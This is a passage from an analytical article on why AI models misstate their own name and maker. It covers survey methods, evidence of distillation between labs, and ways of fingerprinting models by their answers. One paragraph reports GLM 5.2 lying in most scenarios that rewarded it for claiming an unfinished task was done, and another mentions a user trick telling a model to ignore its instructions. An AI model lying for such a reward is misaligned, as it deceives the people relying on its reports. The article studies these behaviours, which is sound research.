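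This probably also explains why Ling-2.6-1T and Ring-2.6-1T named their maker in 40 or 41 of 110 answers in English and in both Chinese scripts. If they went through the same batches, they may have named it almost only when pressed in the last question.

A standard correction for clustered data replaces the number of answers *n* with a smaller effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

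Here *m* is the average batch size, with each batch weighted by its size, and *ρ* is the correlation between answers in the same batch, from 0 (independent) to 1 (always the same). Batches of 10, 30, 30 and 40 give an *m* of about 32. A *ρ* of 0.1 reduces the 110 answers to the equivalent of 27 independent ones and widens the interval to roughly 50% to 85%. A *ρ* of 0.3 reduces them to the equivalent of about 11 and widens the interval to 39% to 95%. Four batches are too few to estimate *ρ* well, so these two values only illustrate how much the correlation could matter.

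At worst, no interval around the 67.3% would be meaningful. Opus 4.8 failed 36 times in simplified Chinese, and all 36 failures could have come from a last batch of 40 answers. If so, it was right 10% of the time on the pressing question and 100% of the time on the others, and the 67.3% mostly reflects how often ZenMux asked each question. Splitting the answers by batch would quickly show whether this happened.

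### Who reads the answers, and which parts

Sorting errors inflate the share of models with at least one wrong answer much more than the share of answers that are wrong. Suppose a judge model misclassifies one in 500 correct answers as giving a wrong name. That adds only 0.2 percentage points to the share of wrong answers. But over 320 answers, a model that always answers correctly has a 47% chance of at least one such error (1 − 0.998³²⁰), so a survey of such models would report that nearly half of them were confused.

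ZenMux's judge seems to be better than that. It recorded no wrong maker for 22 of the 48 models, each of which gave at least 1,000 answers. A judge that mistakenly recorded a wrong maker once in every 500 answers would have left only about six models with a clean record, even if all 48 had always named the right maker. The March sweep's word search can't be checked this way without reading the matches.

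The definition of an error matters at least as much as the judge's accuracy. Lee and colleagues applied three definitions to a single search and got rates of 34%, 25% and 7% for DeepSeek-V3. In the last batch of ZenMux's record for Claude Haiku 4.5, the model often added that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judge noted that name but still marked the answers correct with full confidence, because the maker was right. Li and colleagues also marked the version, so they would have failed the same model.

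How a survey counts abstentions can move a model from one end of a ranking to the other. inclusionAI's three models named a wrong maker in about 0.2% of their answers to ZenMux, one of the better results, but named the right one in only 30.4%, one of the worst. If abstentions are excluded, the models named a wrong maker in about 0.7% of their answers.

The March sweep searched models' visible reasoning as well as their answers. A survey that does this should also report the results for each separately, particularly because some models produce no visible reasoning and so have fewer chances to fail.

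### How people really ask

The surveys also use a narrow range of wordings. The best evidence on how much this might matter comes from *RealityTest*, which covers the related question of whether someone is talking to a person or an AI. Its 784 participants read or heard the start of a conversation, for example with a bank's customer service or a match on a dating site, then wrote or spoke what they would say next to find out which it was.

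Only 31% of the responses asked directly whether the other party was an AI. Another 18% asked about the other party's life ("Are you married?"), 11% asked for something an AI might not manage ("Can we video call?"), and 3% tried a trick, such as telling it to ignore its instructions and give a pancake recipe. The remaining 37% contained no explicit test. People were less direct in dating scenarios, presumably because the question might offend a real match, as AISI's summary of *RealityTest* suggests.

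The researchers compared these questions with 100 machine-written ones, using a measure of how far apart two sentences are in meaning. The average distance was 0.85 for the human questions and 0.53 for the machine-written ones. Restricting the human set to direct questions lowered its average only to 0.78. The 77 questions in the 2024 study, many of which a language model wrote or reworded, may therefore be less varied than 77 human-written questions would be.

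When models were asked directly whether they were AI, the phrasing of the question explained more of the variation in whether they admitted it than the choice of model did. Phrasing accounted for 26% of the variation in text and 37% in speech, while the choice of model accounted for 18% in text and 10% in speech. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate of admission in text, 92%, but it admitted to being AI less than half the time for a fair number of phrasings.

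These percentages may not carry over to questions about a model's name, because "Are you human?" has only two possible answers and the models were playing a role assigned by a system prompt. But wording probably matters for questions about names too, especially since most of Kimi K3's wrong names in one study came from a single phrasing. A survey with eight questions therefore has a small sample of questions, however many answers it collects.

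### Which models, and when

The choice of models to count can change a survey's rate even if the models behave the same. Merging versions of the same family raised the 2024 figure from 26% to 37%, and changing the balance between Chinese and other makers can reverse the ranking of languages. Grouping models can also raise a rate because each group has more chances to fail than a single model, as when one counts ZenMux's makers instead of its models.

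Differences in test dates are harder to account for, because a company can change a model or its hidden instructions without changing the name, as may have happened with Kimi K3 in July. Two surveys that disagree about a model may not have tested the same model with the same instructions.

Surveys could help later ones check whether a model has been replaced by also asking Parikh's one-word questions and publishing the answers. Forty answers to requests such as "Name a color" were enough to identify the right model among 94 candidates 92.5% of the time. If a later survey found a different rate of wrong names but the same most common colours and fruits, a new hidden instruction or a difference in method would be a more likely explanation than a replaced model. The check would probably miss a small amount of extra training on the model's name, because that training might not change its answers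 to the one-word questions.

### What a survey should publish

For its rate to be comparable with another survey's, a survey needs to publish:

- the exact label, host and test date of each model, and a list of the models it excluded, with reasons;
- everything it sent, including each question in each language, any system prompt or follow-ups, and the temperature;
- every answer, matched to its question, with any visible reasoning kept separate;
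- the level at which it marked answers (maker, family, tier or version), and separate counts of right names, wrong names and abstentions for each model, question and language;
- a check of the judge against human readers, with its false alarms and misses reported separately;
- error margins that allow for clustering, for instance by repeatedly redrawing whole questions at random and recalculating the rate.

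*RealityTest* is a good example of how to check a judge. It compared the judge's labels with human labels on 305 responses and reported a kappa of 0.895, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The two LessWrong sweeps already meet much of this list, since both published their prompts, code and data. ZenMux publishes the judge's reason for each verdict on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is more than most surveys do. It leaves out the questions, though. Adding the questions would be easy and would show which wordings Opus 4.8 failed on in simplified Chinese.

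## What a wrong name shows about a model's origins

When Kimi K2.5 introduces itself as Claude, people usually want to know whether Moonshot AI built it by copying Anthropic's model. The name is evidence about the model's origins, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often a model would call itself Claude for other reasons.

### Five explanations

| Explanation | What the company did | What else one would expect |
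|---|---|---|
| Relabelled copy | Passed users' questions to a rival's model | The answers match the rival's on every subject |
| Shared weights | Trained another company's weights further | Similar internals, and the name of the original model or a name that it already gave |
| Deliberate distillation | Collected a rival's answers and trained on them | Traces of the collection, such as accounts and traffic |
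| AI-written text from the web | Trained on pages that contain rivals' answers | The names of the most discussed assistants, already present in the base model |
| Weak name training | Taught the model its own name badly | Many abstentions, or names that change with the wording and the language |

Weak name training explains why a model doesn't give its right name, and the other four explain which wrong name it gives instead. Most wrong names therefore result from weak name training combined with something else. Weak name training alone might produce models like inclusionAI's, which usually give no name.

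Companies commonly build models on another company's weights, often openly. Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, names GLM-5.2 as the base of its Palmyra X6, according to Parikh. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, which Willison quotes, requires products built on it to display "Kimi K2" prominently once they pass 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. A model built on K2.5 might inherit K2.5's tendency to call itself Claude, and the name would then point to Anthropic instead of Moonshot.

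### Olmo and ChatGPT

When Olmo's instruct models give a wrong name, it is nearly always ChatGPT. Ai2 released every stage of Olmo's training, so we know Olmo isn't ChatGPT under another name or a retrained copy of OpenAI's weights.

*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, a July 2026 post on LessWrong, reports the results of putting 22 identity questions to Olmo 3 32B's base model, eight times each. GPT was the name given in 25.6% of answers, Claude in 4.0%, DeepSeek in 4.0% and Gemini in 2.3%. Nobody had yet trained the model to be an assistant, so these names must have come from its earlier training text.

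The researchers searched that text and found 62.8 million mentions of ChatGPT and 65,831 of DeepSeek. ChatGPT was about 950 times as common, yet the base model named GPT only about six times as often as DeepSeek. The counts are a poor guide to the proportions. (They are even less use for Claude and Gemini, because a search for those names also finds paintings and galaxies.)

The researchers then fine-tuned the base model on 1,000 everyday questions and answers, none written by an AI. The share of answers naming GPT still rose to 45.5%. Part of the increase came because the model named an AI model more often, in 62.5% of answers, up from 50.0%. But GPT's share of those names also rose, from 51% to 73%, so teaching the model to answer questions like an assistant was enough to make GPT the name it usually gave.

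That probably accounts for much of what Olmo's finished instruct models do. But ChatGPT makes up nearly all of their wrong names, not just 73%, so answers written by ChatGPT in the post-training data may have added to the effect. Ai2 publishes those data too, so researchers could check by searching them for answers in which the assistant says it comes from OpenAI.

### Passing on a name without mentioning it

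One objection to the distillation theory is that a company copying Claude could replace "Claude" with "Kimi" in the copied answers, but the same experiment shows why this might not work.

The researchers had several AI models answer the 1,000 questions and removed every example that mentioned a model or an AI company. They then fine-tuned Olmo's base model on each teacher's answers separately. These are the shares of its answers that named the GPT or Claude family, where the post reports them:

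| Who wrote the training answers | Named GPT | Named Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no fine-tuning) | 25.6% | 4.0% |
| People | 45.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | | 54.0% |

Answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.5 had little effect on Olmo.

The post attributes the effect to pretraining text, which contains many examples of Claude's writing alongside its name, so the model learns that whoever writes this way is called Claude. To test this, the researchers rewrote Sonnet 4's answers in "caveman" English ("Me talk place names by country") and trained three instruct models on them. The effect almost disappeared in two of the models, so style was the main cause there. In DeepSeek-V3.1 it fell from 66 percentage points to 28, so that model must have picked up something from the content as well.

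Other results fit the explanation. After training on GPT-4o's answers, eight of the nine base models tested named GPT significantly more often. The exception was Pythia, whose training text predates ChatGPT. The fine-tuned models also tended to name an older, better-known version than the one whose answers they were trained on. For example, one Qwen model trained on Sonnet 4's answers introduced itself as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

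Each combination of model and teacher had only one training run, so small differences between them may be noise. But the increase from 2.8% to 52.8% is large and took only 1,000 answers, so we can't infer from a high rate of wrong names whether a company trained on a thousand of Claude's answers or on millions. Results varied much more among the instruct models. Nvidia's Nemotron models hardly changed, perhaps because their identity training was stronger.

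The post concludes that asking a model who it is gives only weak evidence of distillation, because light training on a particular tone can make a model give a wrong name, and post-training can stop a model from giving one.

### Why Kimi names Claude

Three of Moonshot's models, K2, K2-0905 and K2.5, named Claude in 95 to 100% of their wrong answers in the 190-model sweep. They are unlikely to be Claude served under another name, because anyone can download them and run them without contacting Anthropic. In Parikh's audit of K2.5 hosts, all but one of the endpoints that could be scored answered like K2.5, and the exception was closest to K2. Moonshot's models are also unlikely to share Claude's weights, since those aren't public and the accusations against Moonshot concern Claude's answers.

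Text from the web is a better explanation, but on its own it should mostly lead models to call themselves ChatGPT. GPT was the most common name given by every base model in the July experiment except Pythia. Greenblatt's findings about Kimi K3's reasoning suggest that Moonshot may have trained its models specifically not to call themselves ChatGPT, in which case the next most common name could take its place. We can use Olmo's base model to check whether that would be enough. It named some AI model in 88 of 176 answers, including GPT in 45 and Claude in 7. If training had removed every GPT answer and changed nothing else, Claude would make up 7 of the remaining 43 names, or 16%. Moonshot's training text surely differed from Ai2's, and later text contains more of Claude's writing, but 16% is far below 95%.

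So these models were probably trained on a concentrated set of Claude's writing, most likely in post-training. Moonshot could have collected the answers from Claude itself, bought them, or taken them from public collections. Moonshot also published K2's base model, which could be used to test where the name came from. If the base model already calls itself Claude more often than ChatGPT, the source is in its pretraining text, and if only the instruct model does, the source is in post-training.

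### Anthropic's accusations

The best independent evidence comes from Anthropic's records of who used Claude. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and the post describes resellers that spread requests over large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

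Anthropic attributed the accounts to the three companies through internet addresses, request metadata, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same activity. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax while it was still collecting answers. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

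This is much more direct evidence of distillation than a wrong name, but outsiders can't check it because the post summarises the records without publishing them. Anthropic also competes with these companies, and the post uses the accusations to argue for controls on chip exports. Even if every detail is right, the records show what the companies collected but not which models they trained on it. The post gives no dates for Moonshot's campaign, so it doesn't show that these exchanges went into K2, which came out in July 2025.

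The accusations match the wrong names only loosely:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Wrong names from its models |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | M3 named Anthropic in 40 of its 41 wrong answers to ZenMux |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 almost always named Claude when wrong; K2.6 never named a wrong maker to ZenMux |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | V4.1 Flash named OpenAI in 77% of its answers to ZenMux and almost no other rival |

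Even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are 150 times the number that changed Olmo's name, so volume alone can't explain why its model names OpenAI. How a company uses the answers may matter more. Anthropic describes DeepSeek asking Claude to grade answers. A model trained on those grades wouldn't have to see any text Claude wrote, so it could learn a lot from Claude without picking up its style or name.

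thezvi's *On Kimi K3*, a July 2026 commentary, quotes a guess by Gavin Leech that makes the same distinction. Leech guesses that 15% of K3's unusual benchmark gains came from distillation from Claude, with 3 percentage points from imitating Claude's outputs and 12 from using leading models to grade or select training examples. "Distilled from Claude" can therefore describe very different kinds of training.

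Tencent's hy3-preview and Meituan's LongCat each named Anthropic hundreds of times in ZenMux's survey, though the February accusation covered neither company. Anthropic may have missed them, or their models may have learned the name some other way.

### The replies

None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused the company of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

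Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that a senior White House official accused Kimi of copying from Anthropic. Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied that Fable had come out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot would have had to research, distill, train and release a frontier model in 15 days. Xia joked that this would be a Guinness world record.

The reply is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built all of K3 from Fable's answers after Fable's release. It doesn't rule out a short final round of training on those answers. It also doesn't rule out training on answers from earlier Claude models, which Moonshot could have been collecting for months.

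China rejected the American claims and insisted that its AI industry had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) reports that researchers outside the dispute were also sceptical. They pointed to the lack of evidence, and some stressed K3's own technical innovations.

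In September, Anthropic widened its accusations to seven Chinese laboratories in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on activity it had disrupted since December 2025. The named laboratories included Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), and Anthropic linked the largest distillation campaign to Alibaba.

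Anthropic also alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had been routing sensitive user data to Claude. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports that China's internet regulator is investigating the two companies over this. This makes it somewhat less far-fetched that a company's own app might be serving Claude under another name. If the app forwarded a question to Claude and showed the user the reply, "I'm Claude" would be correct. But a company could also send users' questions to Claude just to collect training data. Neither practice would explain why a downloaded copy of K2.5 calls itself Claude.

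### Greenblatt's probe of Kimi K3

In July, Ryan Greenblatt repeatedly asked K3, and Qwen and GPT models for comparison, about their identity. K3 called itself Claude in 7 of 48 answers (15%), while the other models never did in 48 answers each. The rough 95% ranges are 7 to 27% for K3 and 0 to 7% for each of the others. Most of K3's wrong names came from one phrasing of the question, so its range should be wider than this.

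Greenblatt also used prefilling, which means writing the beginning of a model's reply and letting the model continue. K3 filled in the dated identifiers that programmers use to select a Claude model, such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". It reportedly did this only with Claude's identifiers, and Claude models don't give their own current identifiers when tested the same way. Some people concluded that Moonshot must have trained K3 on logs from Anthropic's API, because ordinary chats don't contain these identifiers.

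That goes further than the evidence. The identifiers are public, since programmers write them into their code and Anthropic's published chat prompts have listed them. K3's training text reportedly runs to early 2026, a few months after the date in the Opus 4.5 identifier, so K3 could have learned the string from the web. Claude Opus 4.5's inability to produce the string is also unsurprising, since models seldom identify their own version correctly.

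It is harder to explain why K3 filled in only Claude's identifiers, since public code is full of OpenAI's as well. This suggests that K3 associates itself with Claude in particular. The result also differs from the July experiment, in which models that had picked up a name from style alone mostly gave older versions. The probe strengthens the case for distillation but doesn't show what kind of data was involved.

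Qwen is also a flawed control for testing whether web text made K3 say Claude. The comparison assumes that if web text had this effect on K3, it would have had the same effect on Qwen. But the base versions of Qwen3.5 in the July experiment often called themselves Qwen, which suggests that Alibaba puts its model's name into the pretraining data. Web text may therefore affect what Qwen calls itself much less than it affects most models. And if Anthropic is right about Alibaba, Qwen is also a poor example of a model whose maker kept away from Claude.

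### Does the character come with the name?

The July 2026 study that gave models false names through the system prompt also examined whether models that had learned from Claude contain a Claude-like character. If a model did, the line "You are Claude" should change its behaviour as well as the name it gives.

GLM 5.2 seemed to have such a character. Asked about politically sensitive topics in China, it gave uncensored answers 17% of the time by default and 85% of the time when told it was Claude. It also began using phrases typical of Claude, and used some of them more often than Claude does. "I appreciate" appeared in 61% of its responses, compared with 1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The researchers describe this as a stereotype of how Claude is supposed to talk.

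Part of the change had little to do with Claude. The researchers also tested GLM in scenarios that rewarded lying, such as one with a hiring manager who would only hire candidates who said they had finished a task. GLM lied 63 to 69% of the time without a system prompt and 22% of the time as Claude. But a prompt containing only the date cut the rate to 43%, and any assistant identity cut it to between 20 and 40%. Claude's name wasn't essential for uncensored answers either, since GLM gave them 62 to 81% of the time when told that it came from some Western laboratory.

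Kimi K3 lied in about 1% of the scenarios with or without Claude's name, and its style stayed the same. The censorship test revealed little about the model because Moonshot's service blocked 40 of the 48 requests before they reached it.

GLM, the model with the recognisable Claude character, called itself GLM in all ten answers without a system prompt. The researchers found no separate Claude character in K3, which sometimes called itself Claude. They think Moonshot's training may have merged any material from Claude into K3's ordinary personality. K3's low rate of lying doesn't help to test this, since GPT-5.2's rate is similar.

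Opinions about K3's resemblance to Claude are also mixed. Greenblatt found that it talks about its values like Claude, but reasons more like OpenAI's models. thezvi quotes a user who thought its reasoning followed Claude's pattern, down to ending with decisions about formatting. In the same commentary, Jan Betley reports that K3, like Claude, gives a lower probability that the AI bubble will burst when the question is about investing in Anthropic. It would be odd for K3 to pick this up from a name alone, but a single shared quirk could be a coincidence.

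A model can take on another model's name without its opinions. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred* reports that Qwen3.5-397B called itself Claude in 40.3% of answers after training on Sonnet 4's answers, compared with 4.0% after training on human answers. When asked about Taiwan, the model trained on Sonnet 4's answers still called it an inalienable part of China in all five answers, while Sonnet 4 hedged every time.

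### Claude naming DeepSeek and Qwen

Claude's mistakes are a useful check on these arguments. Claude Opus 4.8 called itself DeepSeek 29 times in ZenMux's survey, mostly in simplified Chinese, and an Anthropic model called itself Qwen in the 190-model sweep. If a wrong name proved distillation, these mistakes would prove that Anthropic had distilled other companies' models, and some people online have concluded that it did.

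Claude calls itself DeepSeek only in Chinese, but that doesn't rule out its having been trained on DeepSeek's answers. If Anthropic had bought Chinese training data that contained those answers, Claude might well show this pattern. Web pages where people have posted DeepSeek's answers would have the same effect, whether or not Anthropic knew about them.

Web text still explains Claude's wrong names better than distillation does, because the names seem to change with the language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 apparently named the French company Mistral when asked in French. Anthropic is unlikely to have distilled a different local company's model for each language, whereas training on local web pages would produce this pattern without anyone intending it. The Kimi K2 models, by contrast, settle on Claude across languages, including English.

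The contrast makes deliberate distillation more likely for Kimi than for Claude, but we can't observe the training data of either.

### How much a name should change one's mind

Bayes' rule makes it possible to put rough numbers on this. Suppose 30% of comparable models learned from a particular teacher's answers. Suppose also that 40% of those models steadily claim to be the teacher, while 5% of the other models do so too. All three figures are invented. For a model that makes the claim, the probability of distillation is:

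$$\frac{0.30\times0.40}{0.30\times0.40+0.70\times0.05}=\frac{0.120}{0.155}\approx77\%$$

For a model that doesn't make it, the probability is:

$$\frac{0.30\times0.60}{0.30\times0.60+0.70\times0.95}=\frac{0.180}{0.845}\approx21\%$$

In the example, the claim raises the probability of distillation from 30% to about 77%, but its absence lowers it only to about 21%, because most distilled models don't make the claim.

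The result depends heavily on the 5%, which covers every innocent explanation for the same name. If 20% of the other models made the claim instead of 5%, it would raise the probability only to 46%. It therefore matters which name a model gives. Models trained on a lot of web text usually fall back on "ChatGPT", so that name should count for much less than "Claude". Claiming to be Claude in English is also better evidence than claiming to be DeepSeek only in Chinese.

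Name training makes a clean record even less informative. Suppose every developer improves its name training, which removes nine in ten of these claims in both groups and leaves 4% and 0.5%. A model that still makes the claim has the same 77% probability of being distilled. For one that doesn't:

$$\frac{0.30\times0.96}{0.30\times0.96+0.70\times0.995}\approx29\%$$

That is almost the 30% we started with. The new training changed what the models call themselves but not the data they had learned from. Qwen3.7 Max may be a real example. It named Alibaba in every answer it gave to ZenMux, and if Anthropic's accusation is right, its maker also ran the largest distillation campaign.

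A hundred answers from one model show that its claim is stable, but they aren't a hundred separate pieces of evidence about its origins, because they share a cause. K2, K2-0905 and K2.5 shouldn't count as three separate pieces either, since they come from one family and may share weights and training data.

### Recognising a model by its answers

A model's answers to other questions are much better evidence of which model is running than the name it gives, because identity training affects them less. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun and colleagues built a classifier that correctly identified which of five chat models wrote a text 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

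Parikh needed only single words. The method uses requests such as "Name a smell" and counts how often each model gives each answer. Most models agree on a favourite answer, so the useful ones are the exceptions that a model keeps repeating. One model says "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground, where most others say "lavender". To identify an unknown model, the program estimates how likely each candidate would be to give each answer received:

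$$p=\frac{\text{times the candidate gave this answer before}+0.1}{\text{times it answered the question}+0.1\,V}$$

*V* is one more than the number of different answers to the question across all models. The 0.1 stops a single new answer from ruling a candidate out. A candidate's score is the sum of the logarithms of *p* over all the answers, and the highest score wins.

Suppose *V* is 20, one candidate gave "petrichor" in six of eight earlier answers, and another never did. The fractions are 6.1/10 and 0.1/10, so a new answer of "petrichor" favours the first candidate by 61 to 1. A few dozen such answers are usually enough to identify one model among 94.

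System prompts make this harder, but not by very much. Parikh tested 14 models on a later day and tried to identify each among all 94 candidates:

| System prompt | 10 questions, asked twice | 20 questions, asked twice | 31 questions, asked twice | 31 questions, asked four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 60% | 82% | 89% | 94% |
| "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." | 56% | 74% | 86% | 91% |

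The invented persona lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 percentage points, while one line in a system prompt made most models accept another company's name at least 90% of the time. To disguise a model, a host could therefore easily change its stated name but would have to do more to hide its habits.

The method always returns the closest of its 94 candidates, even if the true model isn't among them. A close match is therefore easier to interpret when other evidence supports it, as with the supposed Llama 4 Maverick endpoint, whose stated name and token counts also pointed to Gemma 4.

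Lineage is harder to establish. Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model and hasn't named a base for it. Its closest match is Qwen3 235B, by a margin of 2.3 units of log score per question, which makes Palmyra's answers to a typical question about ten times as probable under Qwen's answer patterns as under the next candidate's. Palmyra is also Qwen's closest match. Parikh cites another researcher, Bruckner, who found that the two models' answers were about as similar as two halves of a single model's answers usually are.

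Shared weights would be the natural explanation, but Parikh warns that the match doesn't prove one model comes from the other. Heavy distillation might also make two models alike, as it did when Sun and colleagues trained two base models on the same ChatGPT conversations. Palmyra's requests also include a lot of extra billed text, which may affect its answers.

A poor match doesn't rule out distillation either. A company can train a model on a rival's answers to coding problems without changing what the model says when asked for its favourite smell. Li and colleagues' comparison of word classes had the same limitation, and a more accurate classifier doesn't remove it. Researchers with access to two models' internals can compare them to tell whether the models share weights. They would need the training data, or reliable records of how the company produced it, to tell whether one model learned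 from the other's answers. Ai2 publishes its training data, but Moonshot publishes its models' weights without the data, so the case against Moonshot still depends mainly on records that only Anthropic can check.
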